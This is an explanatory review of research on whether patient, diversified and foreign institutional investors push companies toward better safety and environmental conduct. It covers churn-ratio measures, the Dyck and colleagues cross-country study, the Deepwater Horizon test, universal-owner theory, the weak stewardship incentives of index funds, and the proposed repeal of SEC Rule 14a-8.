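# Long-horizon institutional owners and corporate safety and environmental performance

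## Institutional owners, their time horizons and their means of influence

An institutional investor is an organisation that invests other people's money, such as a pension fund, an insurer, a mutual fund, an index manager or a sovereign wealth fund. *Do Institutional Investors Drive Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Dyck, Lins and colleagues, 2018) reports that institutions own and vote most of the world's shares. Critics have long accused them of pressing companies for quick profits at the expense of spending whose benefits come later or go to others. Spending on safety and pollution control fits that description. For example, a refinery that puts off replacing a corroded pipe reports higher earnings this quarter but may have a leak later.

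Some evidence supports the accusation that institutional investors push companies to cut corners, at least on research budgets. *Identifying and Attracting the “Right” Investors* (Bushee, 2004) summarises Bushee's earlier study of US companies that could have reversed an expected fall in earnings by cutting research and development. Managers were significantly more likely to make the cut where fast-trading institutions dominated the shareholder list. Yet companies with more institutional ownership overall were less likely to cut, which Bushee attributed to professional investors recognising when a company had raised its earnings by cutting research. The pressure therefore seems to come from one kind of institution. This raises the question of whether other financial owners can push companies to pollute less and injure fewer people, and whether the owners of the companies now developing artificial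 intelligence could do anything similar.

### Who the owners are and whose money is at stake

The people who decide how an institution votes its shares rarely bear the gains or losses on them. In a pension fund that promises a fixed pension, the employer (or the taxpayer, for a public fund) generally has to cover a shortfall. In a mutual fund, or a workplace plan that promises no fixed sum, the savers bear all gains and losses and the manager earns a fee. An insurer invests premiums to meet future claims, so its own shareholders carry much of the risk. A sovereign wealth fund invests for a state. Index managers, of which BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street (the "Big Three") are the largest, buy shares in nearly every company in a market and pass the returns to clients for a low fee, which leaves them little reason to spend money supervising any one company.

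Where an institution's money comes from affects its time horizon. Gaspar, Massa and Matos (2005), in *Shareholder investment horizons and the market for corporate control*, point out that savers constantly move money in and out of ordinary mutual funds, which forces the managers to trade, while workplace pension plans usually invest for the long term.

An institution's legal type is a poor guide to how it trades. Bushee sorted US institutions by their trading between 1983 and 2002 and classed 11% of banks, 25% of insurers, 37% of investment advisers and 30% of pension funds and endowments as short-term traders. *Holding Horizon* (Lan, Moneta and Wermers, 2022) found wide differences even among mutual funds in how long managers keep their shares.

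### How researchers measure patience

A long-horizon owner, or patient owner, is an investor that typically holds shares for years. Nobody can observe an intention to hold, so researchers infer it from trading. The usual sign is a low churn ratio, the share of a portfolio that an investor replaces in a period. Gaspar and colleagues computed it for each investor and each quarter from the holdings that large US institutions must report. Their formula simplifies to

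$$\text{churn ratio}_t = \frac{\sum_j |N_{j,t} - N_{j,t-1}| \, P_{j,t}}{\sum_j \tfrac{1}{2}\left(N_{j,t}P_{j,t} + N_{j,t-1}P_{j,t-1}\right)}$$

where *N* is the number of shares the investor holds in company *j* and *P* is the share price. The top line is the value of everything bought or sold during the quarter, and the bottom line is the average size of the portfolio. A rise in price with no trading adds nothing to the top line.

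Gaspar and colleagues measure turnover by adding an investor's purchases and sales and dividing by the value of its portfolio. If a fund worth $100 million sells $10 million of one stock and buys $10 million of another, the ratio is 20%, although the fund has replaced only a tenth of its portfolio. They therefore halve the ratio before converting it into a holding period. Among owners of US companies involved in takeovers between 1980 and 1999, the median ratio was 39% a quarter, which means that investors replaced nearly 20% of their portfolios each quarter, or about 80% a year. Dividing 12 months by 0.8 gives a typical holding period of 15 months, so "long-term" is a fairly low standard if it means only "longer than the median".

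To describe a company's ownership, researchers average the churn ratios of its institutional owners, weighted by the size of each owner's stake. This average reflects how much those investors trade overall, but it can mislead about how long they have owned that particular company, since an investor who trades often may still hold one stock for a decade. Quarterly snapshots also miss shares that an investor buys and sells between reports. For mutual funds, researchers often use the turnover ratio from the funds' own reports instead. *New Data Shed Light on Mutual Fund Time Horizons* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes this ratio as flawed but the only widely available measure.

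Bushee scored each institution on the size of its stakes as well as the stability of its holdings, then used a statistical grouping method to form three classes. "Transient" institutions (31%) trade often and hold small stakes. "Dedicated" institutions (8%) hold large stakes for a long time. "Quasi-indexers" (61%) hold small stakes in a great many companies and seldom sell, much like index funds. His examples from each class differ widely in their 2001 averages.

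| | Numeric Investors (transient) | Berkshire Hathaway (dedicated) | CalPERS, California's public pension fund (quasi-indexer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of portfolio sold each quarter | 73.7% | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| Stocks held for at least two years | 25.1% | 75.0% | 98.1% |
| Average stake in each company | 0.4% | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Number of stocks | 501 | 26 | 1,988 |

In the notes to his data, Wharton's *Institutional Investor Classification Data*, Bushee warns that managers running many mutual funds often change class from one year to the next. Many researchers therefore assign each institution its most common class for all years, which hides any real change in its investing habits.

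### Four traits that are easy to confuse

The terms "long-term", "large", "foreign" and "responsible" do not all describe the same investors, though writers on this subject often use them as if they did. A finding about owners with one of these traits may not apply to owners with another.

Patience gives an owner a reason to care about a company's later years. An investor who expects to sell in four months has little to gain from learning how a company inspects its pipelines, as Gaspar and colleagues' argument about monitoring implies. A large stake gives an owner a reason to pay for the learning. CalPERS and Berkshire Hathaway were both patient in 2001, but if each had spent a million dollars persuading a company to fix a hazard, Berkshire would have collected about 11% of any gain in the company's value and CalPERS less than 1%. (An investor that owns a slice of nearly the whole market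 may have a further reason to act, because it bears part of the harm one company does to others.)

The effect of an investor's foreign origin is harder to separate from that of its values. Dyck and colleagues studied 3,277 companies in 41 countries outside the United States from 2004 to 2013, a sample in which foreigners held more than two thirds of all institutional ownership. When they divided foreign investors by home country, only those from countries with strong environmental and social norms were associated with better ratings of company conduct. A simple comparison of foreign and domestic investors would have attributed this result to foreign ownership in general. By region, only European investors had a detectable effect, while American investors had none, abroad or at home. Any tendency of foreign owners to raise standards may therefore be specific to Europeans and reflect the social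 expectations they face at home. Pension funds were an exception to the national pattern, as they were associated with higher ratings wherever they came from.

### The means of influence, from the mildest to the harshest

Stewardship is the use of an owner's rights and influence to change how a company is run. It mostly begins with engagement, which means direct, usually private talks between an investor and a company's managers or board. *Behind the Scenes* (McCahery, Sautner and Starks, 2015), a survey of 143 institutional investors, found that 63% had held such talks with managers in the previous five years and 45% had spoken to a board without the managers present. Only 18% had criticised a company publicly at a meeting, and 16% had filed a shareholder proposal of their own, according to McCombs School of Business' *The Threat of Exit*. Long-term investors intervened more than short-term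 ones. The percentages are probably too high for investors at large, because the researchers sent about 3,300 invitations and 111 of the 143 answers came from people they had reached at governance and pension conferences or through personal and targeted contacts. Even these respondents complained that other shareholders free-ride on their efforts and that laws against "acting in concert" make it risky to cooperate.

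Investors can engage with a company without voting rights, but those who can vote against the board will get a more attentive hearing. Voting is the next step up from engagement. The Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) explains that US state law gives the board the power to manage a company, while shareholders vote on directors, mergers, charter changes and some pay plans. The vote on directors matters most for safety because directors can replace the chief executive. In most years the board's candidates stand unopposed, so a vote against one of them is only a public rebuke. To remove directors, investors generally have to back a rival slate, which costs money. With multi-class shares, some shares carry more votes than others and some may carry none, so a founder can win every such contest while owning a minority of the company.

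A shareholder proposal is a request that a shareholder puts to a vote at a company's annual meeting. In the US, the vote is usually not binding. Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, sets out when a company must include a proposal in the voting papers it sends to all shareholders. The text of the rule, *Shareholder proposals*, requires a shareholder to have held at least $2,000 of shares for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one. The shares must also be "entitled to vote on the proposal", which excludes investors who own only non-voting shares. Companies may also leave out proposals about "ordinary business operations", which could cover a good deal of safety practice.

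Few environmental and social shareholder proposals win a vote. Dyck and colleagues traced 147 of them at 53 Canadian companies and found that those put to a vote received about 10% support on average. They still counted 45% of the environmental proposals and 21% of the social ones as successes, nearly all because the company came to terms before a vote. Their definition of success was generous, since it included "productive discussions", but the pattern makes sense if investors file proposals mainly to gain leverage in private talks.

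American investors may soon lose Rule 14a-8, the federal rule that requires companies to include qualifying shareholder proposals in their proxy materials. Keel, May and colleagues report in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* that SEC staff stopped answering most company requests to exclude proposals in late 2025 and stopped answering the rest in August 2026. After the first change, companies included a larger share of proposals. They had printed 66% of known proposals by mid-June 2026, up from 59% a year earlier, according to Reuters figures in IR Impact's *SEC steps back as proxy referee* (2026). On 16 September, the SEC proposed abolishing the rule. It argues in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) that the rule exceeds its legal authority and that state law and company documents should settle the matter. Public comments closed on 20 November,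 and a final vote could come before the 2027 season of annual meetings, according to McRitchie's *Lobby Day* (2026), a post urging Congress to oppose the change.

Lawsuits are a harsher and rarer means of influence. Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for neglecting their duties, with any damages going to the company, or sue the company for misleading them about a risk. They generally must have owned or traded the shares to bring such suits, but the shares need not carry votes. The suits tend to come after the damage, and they improve safety mainly by prompting directors at other companies to act to avoid being sued. Investors can also sue to defend milder tools, such as shareholder proposals. IR Impact counted six federal lawsuits over excluded proposals after the SEC's staff first scaled back its role in reviewing exclusions.

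Investors can also sell their shares. In the survey by McCahery and colleagues, 39% had sold shares over poor governance in the previous five years, usually after talks had failed, and 42% thought the threat of sale disciplined managers. Selling requires no votes, but the buyer may care less about the problem, and it hurts managers only if enough investors sell to push down the price. An index fund cannot sell a company that remains in its index. Large investors rarely sell over environmental and social conduct. Dyck and colleagues note that Norway's state fund held shares in more than 9,050 companies at the end of 2015 and had blacklisted 66. They also tested whether poor ratings drove institutions away in later years and found no sign of it. They inferred by elimination that private talks are the most likely channel of influence, since nobody has a full record of the talks.

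As a last resort, an institution can refuse to provide new capital. A company receives money from investors only when it issues new shares or borrows, not when existing shares change hands. A refusal therefore puts heavy pressure on a company that spends more than it earns, but little on one that can fund itself from profits. This too requires no votes, and a prospective investor can demand conditions before owning any shares, but it fails if someone else provides the money.

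### Scores and outcomes

Much of the research on responsible ownership relies on E&S scores, a data vendor's ratings of a company's environmental and social conduct. Dyck and colleagues used scores from the vendor Thomson Reuters, whose analysts collected 148 items from annual reports, sustainability reports, campaign groups and the news. For one version of the score, the researchers converted the items into marks from zero to one, most of them either zero or one, and averaged them by subject. One item asks whether a company's greenhouse gas emissions, divided by its sales, are below the industry median. The mark for that item can stay the same when a company far above the median halves its emissions, or when a company below it doubles both its sales and its emissions. Companies also earn marks for having policies, which cost less to write than to carry out.

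The effects on these scores are also modest. A rise of 16.8 percentage points in institutional ownership was associated with a 4.5% higher environmental score, or about 1.6 points above the average of 35.4 out of 100.

Measured outcomes include the tonnes of a chemical a plant releases, the number of workers injured, and failures of tailings dams, which hold back the wet waste left by mining. They are closer to what people outside the company care about, but they have faults too. Plants report their own releases to the Toxics Release Inventory, the US register of listed toxic chemicals, and employers keep their own injury logs. Dam failures are hard to hide but too rare for any statistical test to distinguish careful owners from lucky ones. Even so, a fall in tonnes or injuries is much stronger evidence than a rise in a score.

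### Comparing changes instead of levels

Patient investors may simply prefer clean companies, so clean companies would have patient owners even if those owners did nothing. Researchers often address this problem with difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in affected firms with the change in similar unaffected firms. Suppose that plants whose parent company gains a large patient owner release an average of 100 tonnes of pollutants a year beforehand and 80 afterwards, a fall of 20 tonnes. Over the same years, similar plants with no new owner go from 90 tonnes to 78, perhaps because a new regulation applied to everyone. Researchers would infer that 12 of the 20 tonnes would have gone anyway and estimate the owner's effect as a reduction of 8 tonnes a year.

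This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new owner. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to do so. If the patient investor bought in because it expected a clean-up, the 8 tonnes should be attributed to the clean-up, not the new owner.

Dyck and colleagues used the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, which investors had not anticipated, to test the link between institutional ownership and environmental scores. They fixed each company's institutional ownership at its level before the spill and compared 2009–2010 with 2011–2012. The link grew stronger after the spill among oil, gas and mining companies, and by more than in other industries. Social scores showed no such shift, which is evidence against a general trend towards corporate responsibility, since that would probably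 have raised both. However, the companies with many institutional owners may also have been the ones that regulators and journalists watched most closely after the spill. Because the test relied on environmental scores, it also cannot show whether any of these companies spilled less oil.

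## The case that patient and foreign owners raise standards

Shareholders pay for a company's precautions but receive only part of the benefit. How much they receive depends on how long they keep their shares and what else they own. Some also care what people in their home countries think of the companies they hold. Those who believe patient, diversified and foreign owners raise standards argue that these owners therefore want precautions other shareholders would refuse, and that managers respond.

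### Staying long enough to benefit

Suppose a refinery can spend $50 million on new pipework that will last five years and save an expected $20 million a year in leaks, stoppages and fines. An investor who keeps the refinery for five years saves $100 million, a net gain of $50 million, but one who sells after a year saves only $20 million and loses $30 million if the buyer pays nothing extra for the new pipes. The spending breaks even after two and a half years, twice the typical holding period of 15 months in Gaspar and colleagues' data. The same is true for an investor with 5% of the shares, whose costs and savings are both 5% of these amounts.

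All this depends on the share price. If buyers knew about the pipes and paid in full for the remaining $80 million of savings, the investor who sold after one year would gain $50 million, as much as the one who stayed. Even if they paid for only half of those savings, the one-year investor would gain $10 million. But buyers may well overlook the pipes, because the accounts show what the pipes cost but not the leaks they prevented, and managers know far more about the state of a refinery than outside shareholders do.

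*Investor Horizons and Corporate Policies* (2009) turns this into a model. A fraction *x* of a company's shareholders will sell before an investment pays off, and the share price leaves out a fraction *δ* of the investment's future profits. Short-term owners therefore value a dollar of future profit at 1 − *δ*, and long-term owners value it at a full dollar. If managers look after the average shareholder, they value it at

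$$x(1-\delta) + (1-x) = 1 - \delta x$$

In the extreme case, all $100 million of the refinery's savings arrive after the short-term owners have sold, and the price leaves out all of them (*δ* = 1). If those owners hold 60% of the shares, managers count the savings as $40 million and reject the $50 million precaution. If they hold 40%, managers count the savings as $60 million and approve it.

The paper tested the model on US companies between 1985 and 2007. It counted investors as long-term if they had sold no more than 35% of what they held three years earlier. Among companies whose shares looked cheap, those with more long-term owners paid out less cash to shareholders and invested more, including in research and development. The pattern held for index investors, who could not have picked companies for their investment plans. It was generally stronger for investors with small stakes than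 for investors with large ones. That suggests patient owners can affect a company without speaking to its managers, who may find it safer to invest when fewer of their shareholders want cash now.

None of these studies measured safety. Research spending and pipe replacement both cost money now and pay off later, but it is an assumption that findings about one apply to the other. The older evidence on whether companies underinvest is also thin. Froot, Perold and Stein (1991), in *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons*, found circumstantial signs of an information gap that could make companies invest too little, but no direct evidence that they did.

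Patient investors seem to prefer companies with good records. In *Corporate ESG Profiles and Investor Horizons*, Starks, Venkat and Zhu (2021) found that long-term investors' portfolios had an average ESG score, which combines environmental, social and corporate governance ratings, of 0.91, against 0.42 for short-term investors' portfolios. The version published in the *Journal of Finance*, *Corporate ESG Profiles and Investor Horizons* (2026), adds that the preference weakened after regulatory changes shortened investors' horizons, which is a good reason to think that the horizon itself matters. However, buying shares in well-run companies does not improve how they are run. The published version also found that long-term investors hold their shares through poor earnings but sell quickly after a bad environmental or social incident. Fear of such a sale may make managers more careful, but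 an owner who sells after an accident can no longer insist on repairs.

### Owning the rest of the market

Patience alone would not be enough if most of the damage from an accident fell on others. Suppose the same refinery has a probability *p* = 1% of a major explosion, which a precaution costing *c* = $50 million would prevent. The explosion would cost the refinery's owners *L* = $3 billion. It would also cost other companies *H* = $4 billion, because neighbouring plants would have to close, insurers to pay claims and customers to buy more expensive fuel elsewhere.

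An investor who owns only the refinery wants the precaution if

$$pL > c$$

The left side is 1% of $3 billion, or $30 million, so this investor refuses to spend $50 million, however patient and well informed. A universal owner, which holds a slice of nearly the whole market, also bears the losses of the other companies and wants the precaution if

$$p(L + H) > c$$

Here the left side is 1% of $7 billion, or $70 million, and the precaution is worth buying.

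The calculation assumes that the investor owns the same percentage of every company. Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, states the condition more generally, saying that an investor should act if its share of the cost is smaller than its share of the benefit to the rest of its portfolio. The precaution has a net cost to the refinery of $20 million and saves the other companies an expected $40 million, so an investor with 6% of the refinery would want the precaution if it owned more than 3% of the others. An index fund easily meets this condition because it holds roughly the same percentage of each company. An owner like Berkshire Hathaway, with large stakes in a couple of dozen companies, may well not meet it, despite having more power over each one.

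Harm caused by one company can affect an investor's other holdings through clean-up costs, higher insurance premiums, taxes and more expensive inputs, according to the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Universal Owners*. Some of these costs arrive slowly, so a universal owner also has to be patient.

This differs from the familiar claim that pollution and accidents are bad for business. According to *Universal Owners, Shareholder Primacy, and Stakeholderism*, ordinary responsible investors treat harm to others as a risk that will hurt the company through regulation, changing norms or a damaged reputation. In the refinery's case, they would argue that *L* is larger than managers think. A universal owner's other holdings already bear the cost of the harm, whether or not anyone punishes the refinery.

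A universal owner still ignores harm that falls outside its portfolio. If $3 billion of the $4 billion fell on local residents instead of other companies, the universal owner would count only $4 billion in losses. It would value the precaution at $40 million and refuse it, although the explosion would do the same damage. The argument is therefore stronger for harm that spreads through the whole economy than for a leak that poisons one town.

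Gordon (2022), in *Systematic Stewardship*, reaches a similar conclusion from portfolio theory. An investor who holds thousands of companies is hardly affected by one company's misfortune, but still bears systematic risk, which hits the whole market and cannot be diversified away. Gordon therefore argues that index funds should aim their stewardship at systematic risk, and uses climate change as the main example. On this account, a fund that presses companies to cut emissions is looking after its clients' money and need not ask them to sacrifice returns for the good of society.

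Condon estimated what BlackRock would gain or lose by forcing Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40%. If each company's share price fell by 20% as a result, BlackRock would lose $6.3 billion on the two holdings. She then used DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, to estimate the damage that BlackRock's portfolio would avoid if 1% of industrial emissions disappeared every year until 2100. With future damage discounted at 7% a year, this came to $9.7 billion, more than the loss on the shares. Condon calls this an oversimplification. It leaves out how other oil producers would respond, and if they pumped what Exxon and Chevron did not, much of the $9.7 billion benefit would be lost.

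Condon's evidence that investors think this way is how they have treated energy companies. In 2017, 18 shareholder proposals asked fossil fuel companies and utilities to report how they would fare in a world that limited warming to two degrees. The proposals won 41% of the vote on average, compared with about 10% for Canadian proposals, and three passed. Index funds were among the most vocal in demanding such reports, although they cannot sell the shares and have little use for a more accurate price of any one company. Less diversified shareholders gave climate proposals less support. Condon argues that they should have been just as keen if the proposals were simply good for the company. But they may have had other reasons to vote no, such as loyalty to the managers or their politics, so the voting pattern is consistent with her theory but does not prove it.

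The theory fits pension funds better than index managers. A pension fund pays all its members from one pool, so they share the same gains and losses. BlackRock also runs funds for clients who hold only energy shares and would lose if it voted all its shares for the good of the wider market. *Universal Ownership in the Anthropocene* therefore reserves "universal owner" for the institutions whose money is at stake and calls the large index managers "universal managers". Kahan and Rock (2023) raise two deeper objections, that rivals may cancel out the benefit and that corporate law expects directors to serve a single company.

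### Taking norms abroad

Investors may also want safer or cleaner companies because people around them do. Dyck and colleagues describe an investment manager with two targets for a company's environmental and social performance. One, *x*ₒ, maximises the company's value. The other, *x*꜀, is what people in the manager's community would like to see. The manager dislikes missing either target, and dislikes large misses much more than small ones. If *w* is the weight on the community's wishes, the manager minimises

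$$(1-w)(x - x_o)^2 + w(x - x_c)^2$$

and the best choice is the weighted average (1 − *w*)*x*ₒ + *wx*꜀. With a value-maximising level of 40, a community ideal of 60 and a weight of one quarter, the manager presses for 45. That is more than the company's financial interest justifies, so this argument, unlike the horizon argument, predicts that some owners will push companies to overspend on good conduct.

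Fund managers have practical reasons to care about opinion in their home country, where they raise money from savers and rely on contacts. According to Dyck and colleagues, a Dutch fund that invests in an American company will therefore push it towards Dutch standards, but an American fund will not put similar pressure on a Dutch company.

Foreign investors are useful for testing this idea. If Swedish companies with Swedish owners behave well, the owners may not be the cause, since Swedish managers share the same norms. A Swedish fund's influence on a company in Brazil or Japan is easier to separate from the influence of the company's home country.

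Dyck and colleagues measured national norms by countries' environmental records, the strength of their worker protection laws, and answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. European countries took the top 17 places in the combined ranking, led by Sweden, Norway and the Netherlands, while the United States came 32nd of 38. Environmental records and employment laws are indirect evidence of what people think a company should do, and both tend to be stronger in wealthier countries. The researchers therefore removed the part of each measure that national income or investor protection could explain, and investors from countries with strong norms still had significantly more effect than the others.

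### The evidence from 41 countries

Half of the observations in Dyck and colleagues' main sample, which excludes American companies, come from Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia. The researchers related each company's score to its institutional ownership a year earlier. They controlled for the company's size, debt, profitability, market valuation and physical assets, whether its shares also traded in the US, and differences between countries, industries and years.

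A rise of one standard deviation in institutional ownership (16.8 percentage points) was associated with a 4.5% higher environmental score and a 2.1% higher social score. With the vendor's own weighting of the same data, the figures were larger, at 6.8% and 8.2%, partly because the vendor's scores are more spread out. At the average company, all four effects are between 0.08 and 0.14 of a standard deviation in the score, so institutional ownership explains only a small part of why some companies score better than others.

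The average hides large differences between investors. The table shows the rise in a company's score associated with each additional percentage point of ownership. The figures come from several calculations, and an asterisk marks those that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Type of owner | Environmental score | Social score |
|---|---|---|
| All institutions | 0.27%* | 0.12%* |
| UN PRI signatories | 0.77%* | 0.27%* |
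| Non-signatories | 0.07% | 0.05%* |
| Domestic institutions | 0.44%* | 0.18%* |
| Foreign, from strong-norm countries | 0.95%* | 0.56%* |
| Foreign, from weak-norm countries | 0.00% | 0.06%* |
| Foreign, from Europe | 0.81%* | 0.28%* |
| Foreign, from the Americas | −0.09% | 0.01% |
| Foreign, from Asia and Australasia | 0.63% | 0.06% |
| Foreign pension funds, strong-norm countries | 2.67%* | 0.59% |
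| Foreign pension funds, weak-norm countries | 1.43% | 0.74%* |

Signatories of the United Nations-backed Principles for Responsible Investment (UN PRI) promise to weigh environmental and social matters when they invest and to be active owners. A rise of 16.8 points in signatories' ownership was associated with an environmental score 13.0% higher and a social score 4.6% higher. The share of institutional owners that had signed rose from zero to 57% over the sample period. But signing was voluntary, and investors who were already pressing companies had the most reason to sign, so the promise itself may have changed little.

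The figures for foreign investors support the argument about norms. Dyck and colleagues estimate that environmental scores would rise by 7.4%, and social scores by 5.2%, if investors from weak-norm countries behaved like those from strong-norm ones. The result held when they left out American and British investors, who hold most of the foreign stakes. They have weaker evidence for their claim that only European investors had an effect. The environmental estimate for Asian and Australasian investors is nearly as large as the European one but far less precise, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

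Outside the US, domestic institutional ownership was more strongly associated with better scores than foreign ownership was on average, though less strongly than ownership by foreigners from countries with strong norms. Domestic owners and managers live in the same society, so these figures can't show who influenced whom. But the estimates don't suggest that replacing domestic owners with foreign ones would generally raise standards, and they suggest it would lower them if the new owners came from countries with weak norms.

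Pension fund ownership was associated with better scores in 15 of 16 estimates, at the looser 10% significance level, whatever the norms of the funds' home country. Among foreign owners from countries with strong norms, each percentage point held by pension funds was associated with more than four times as much improvement in environmental scores as a point held by mutual funds and other money managers. Hedge funds, which usually trade quickly, had no detectable effect. These results are the study's best support for the horizon argument, but they are indirect, because Dyck and colleagues did not use churn ratios here and Bushee classed 30% of US pension funds and endowments as short-term traders. Hedge funds also held only 1.5% of institutional shares, too little for a precise estimate.

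Dyck and colleagues ran the same tests on a separate sample of American companies. US institutions had no detectable effect on environmental scores. Their ownership had a small, statistically significant link with social scores, which the researchers trace mostly to training and staff development, although they summarise the results as no effect on environmental or social performance. Ownership by foreign investors from countries with strong norms was associated with better scores of both kinds. The link per percentage point of ownership was even stronger than in the rest of the world, but these investors held only about 5% of the average American company, so their total effect was smaller.

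Foreign investors may instead have picked companies that were already cleaner. Haider and Onali, in *Foreign institutional investors and corporate governance*, concluded this from data on US companies between 2007 and 2018. They found that foreign institutions influenced how far companies expanded abroad, but that good environmental performance attracted the institutions rather than resulting from their investment. Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2023), in *Green Tilts*, also found that European institutions and UN PRI signatories favour greener shares. Dyck and colleagues attribute the most influence to these same groups.

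Dyck and colleagues tried to rule this out in several ways. They compared each company with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference between clean and dirty companies. They also looked at companies that joined a world share index compiled by the data firm MSCI. Funds that follow the index have to buy these companies whatever their record, so the purchases should have little to do with the companies' conduct. The ownership predicted by index membership was still associated with higher scores. But joining an index also attracts analysts and journalists, whose attention may have caused some of the improvement. The results also held after accounting for how much information each company published, which matters because a company can raise its score just by disclosing more.

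Kannen, Semrau and Steglich (2026) found similar evidence in 31 countries in Eastern Europe, Central Asia and North Africa. Firms with foreign owners were more likely to adopt management practices for monitoring and reducing their environmental impact. The link depended on the owner's home country as well as the host country, and it held only in high- and upper-middle-income host countries. The study covered all kinds of foreign ownership, so the result may be due more to multinational parent companies than to pension funds.

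### The Deepwater Horizon test

Owners' influence is easiest to see when something suddenly gives them a reason to use it. On 20 April 2010, BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Investors in every oil company learned that weak precautions could cost far more than they had supposed, which raised their estimates of *p* and *L* from the refinery example. If institutions influence companies, those in which they held more shares should have improved more after the spill. Dyck and colleagues checked this with the test already outlined, holding ownership fixed at its level before the spill. For each company, they combined 2009 and 2010 into one "before" observation and 2011 and 2012 into one "after" observation.

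They then checked whether the link between ownership and environmental scores had grown among extractive companies alone. They did this for 111 companies in oil and gas extraction, 151 in oil and petroleum products, and 303 in mining of all kinds, including oil and gas. They also checked whether the link had grown more among extractive companies than among the more than 2,200 other companies in the sample.

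Among the extractive companies alone, the link grew in all three groups. A company with 16.8 percentage points more institutional ownership than another gained an extra 2.0% to 3.6% in its environmental score, or roughly one point out of 100. In the comparison with other industries, only the result for the broad mining group was statistically significant at the 5% level. The results for the two oil groups were not, although the spill was most relevant to their companies. Dyck and colleagues call the two sets of findings "very similar". That is generous, but the oil groups are small, and the estimate for oil and gas extraction was larger than the one for mining.

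The timing is also a problem, because the "before" observation includes 2010, most of which came after the blowout, and scores for that year draw partly on reports that companies published in early 2011. If companies reacted quickly, the test counted some of their improvement as "before" and understated the effect. With only one observation before the spill, the test also cannot show whether companies with more institutional owners were already improving faster.

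The two-year "after" period is also short. In that time a company can write a spill-response policy and appoint someone to run it, both of which can raise its score, but replacing equipment often takes longer. Studies of pollution at individual plants come closer to showing whether owners change what a company releases.

Dyck and colleagues did not test whether regulators, insurers, lenders or campaigners caused the improvement by pressing hardest on companies with many institutional owners. Social scores did not change, but that does not rule this out, since regulators worried about oil spills would also have left social policies alone.

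Dyck and colleagues similarly found that the link between institutional ownership and companies' environmental and social scores strengthened in the two years after the financial crisis of 2008–09. Earlier research had found that companies with higher scores kept more of their share value during the crisis, which gave investors a financial reason to want higher scores. The crisis hit every company, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

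Both tests suggest that institutions respond when good conduct looks more profitable for the company itself. Neither is much of a test of universal ownership, because BP's own shareholders bore its losses. An investor who owned shares only in one oil company would have had the same reason to demand more care from it after April 2010.

### Why private talks are the likely channel

Dyck and colleagues support private engagement as the explanation by ruling out alternatives. They found no sign that low scores drove institutions away. They also found that the same institutions held 85% of a typical company's institutional shares from one year to the next, so most owners stayed long enough to talk with the company.

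Public pressure was too rare to explain effects across 41 countries. In Canada, where the researchers could trace shareholder proposals, companies received one on an environmental or social subject in only 6% of company-years. Fewer than 40% of these proposals came to a vote, and only 6% of the successful environmental ones did. Environmental scores rose in the two years after a proposal, but social scores did not clearly rise. Proposals therefore seem to work, but most companies never received one. The most likely explanation is private talks, which McCahery and colleagues' survey found to be common.

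The researchers' test does not rule out threats to sell, however. A threat can work without anyone selling, and the test would miss it because ownership would not fall. Managers may also anticipate what their shareholders want, as in the model in *Investor Horizons and Corporate Policies*, where long-term owners change a company's decisions without taking part in running it. If so, an institution's record of meetings and letters could understate its influence. The record could also overstate that influence, because a company that already planned to replace its pipes has an incentive to let a large shareholder take the credit.

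## The case that large owners change little or make matters worse

Private talks with a company's managers cost money, because someone has to study the company before telling them what to fix. Sceptics doubt that the largest owners have enough reason to pay for this work, or that the law allows them to use their power for the good of the wider market. Since 2024, American politicians and regulators have also made it riskier for these owners to use their power this way.

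### What an index manager earns from a safer company

Take an index manager that charges its clients 0.05% of their money each year and holds 8% of a company worth $100 billion. The stake is worth $8 billion. If closer oversight raised the company's value by 1%, or $1 billion, the stake would gain $80 million. The manager's yearly income would rise by

$$0.0005 \times 0.08 \times \$1\text{ billion} = \$40{,}000$$

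and the clients would keep nearly all of the gain.

An engineer who can judge whether a refinery's pipes are sound might cost $200,000 a year. The manager would earn that back in fees within a year only if the engineer's work raised the company's value by 5%, or $5 billion. If the work raised the value by 1% and the gain lasted, earning back the $200,000 would take five years. An investor with the same stake and its own money at risk would recover the cost from a rise of 0.0025%.

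Competition makes the problem worse because rival funds tracking the same index get the same rise in the share price without paying for the engineer. The manager who hires one therefore has higher costs than its rivals and no better returns to advertise.

In *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance*, Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) concluded that index managers have strong incentives to spend too little on stewardship and to defer too much to company managers. Companies choose who runs their employees' retirement plans, so a fund manager who votes against executives may lose their business. Bebchuk and Hirst estimated that each of the Big Three spent less than 0.2% of its fee income on stewardship.

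Index funds that defer to the board could leave a company worse run than if the funds did not exist. Suppose the Big Three hold 20% of the votes and always back the board. A challenger who wants to replace directors after a string of accidents then needs 50 of the remaining 80 percentage points, or 62.5% of the other votes. But the same block protects a careful board from a hedge fund that wants to cut the maintenance budget, so the net effect on safety depends on which kind of challenger is more common.

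A manager can earn more from a policy that covers thousands of companies at once. If a manager with $5 trillion in shares adopted a voting rule that raised their value by 0.1%, its clients would gain $5 billion and it would collect another $2.5 million a year in fees, enough to pay a dozen engineers. Index managers therefore have some reason to write general voting rules and ask every company for the same disclosures, but much less reason to look for hazards at individual sites, such as a corroded pipe at a refinery.

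### Owning the whole market without acting for it

The universal-owner argument relies on market-wide gains. When applied to index funds, it is called "portfolio primacy", the theory that these funds will look after the value of their whole portfolio even when one company in it loses. Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, examined the theory on climate change, where it should be strongest, and concluded that we should have "very modest expectations" of it.

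Large owners have limited influence partly because most companies around the world, including most carbon emitters, are private or have a controlling shareholder. Index funds own no shares in the private companies and cannot outvote the controlling shareholder in the others. An oil company under pressure can also sell a dirty field to a private buyer, which improves the listed company's record without making the field any cleaner.

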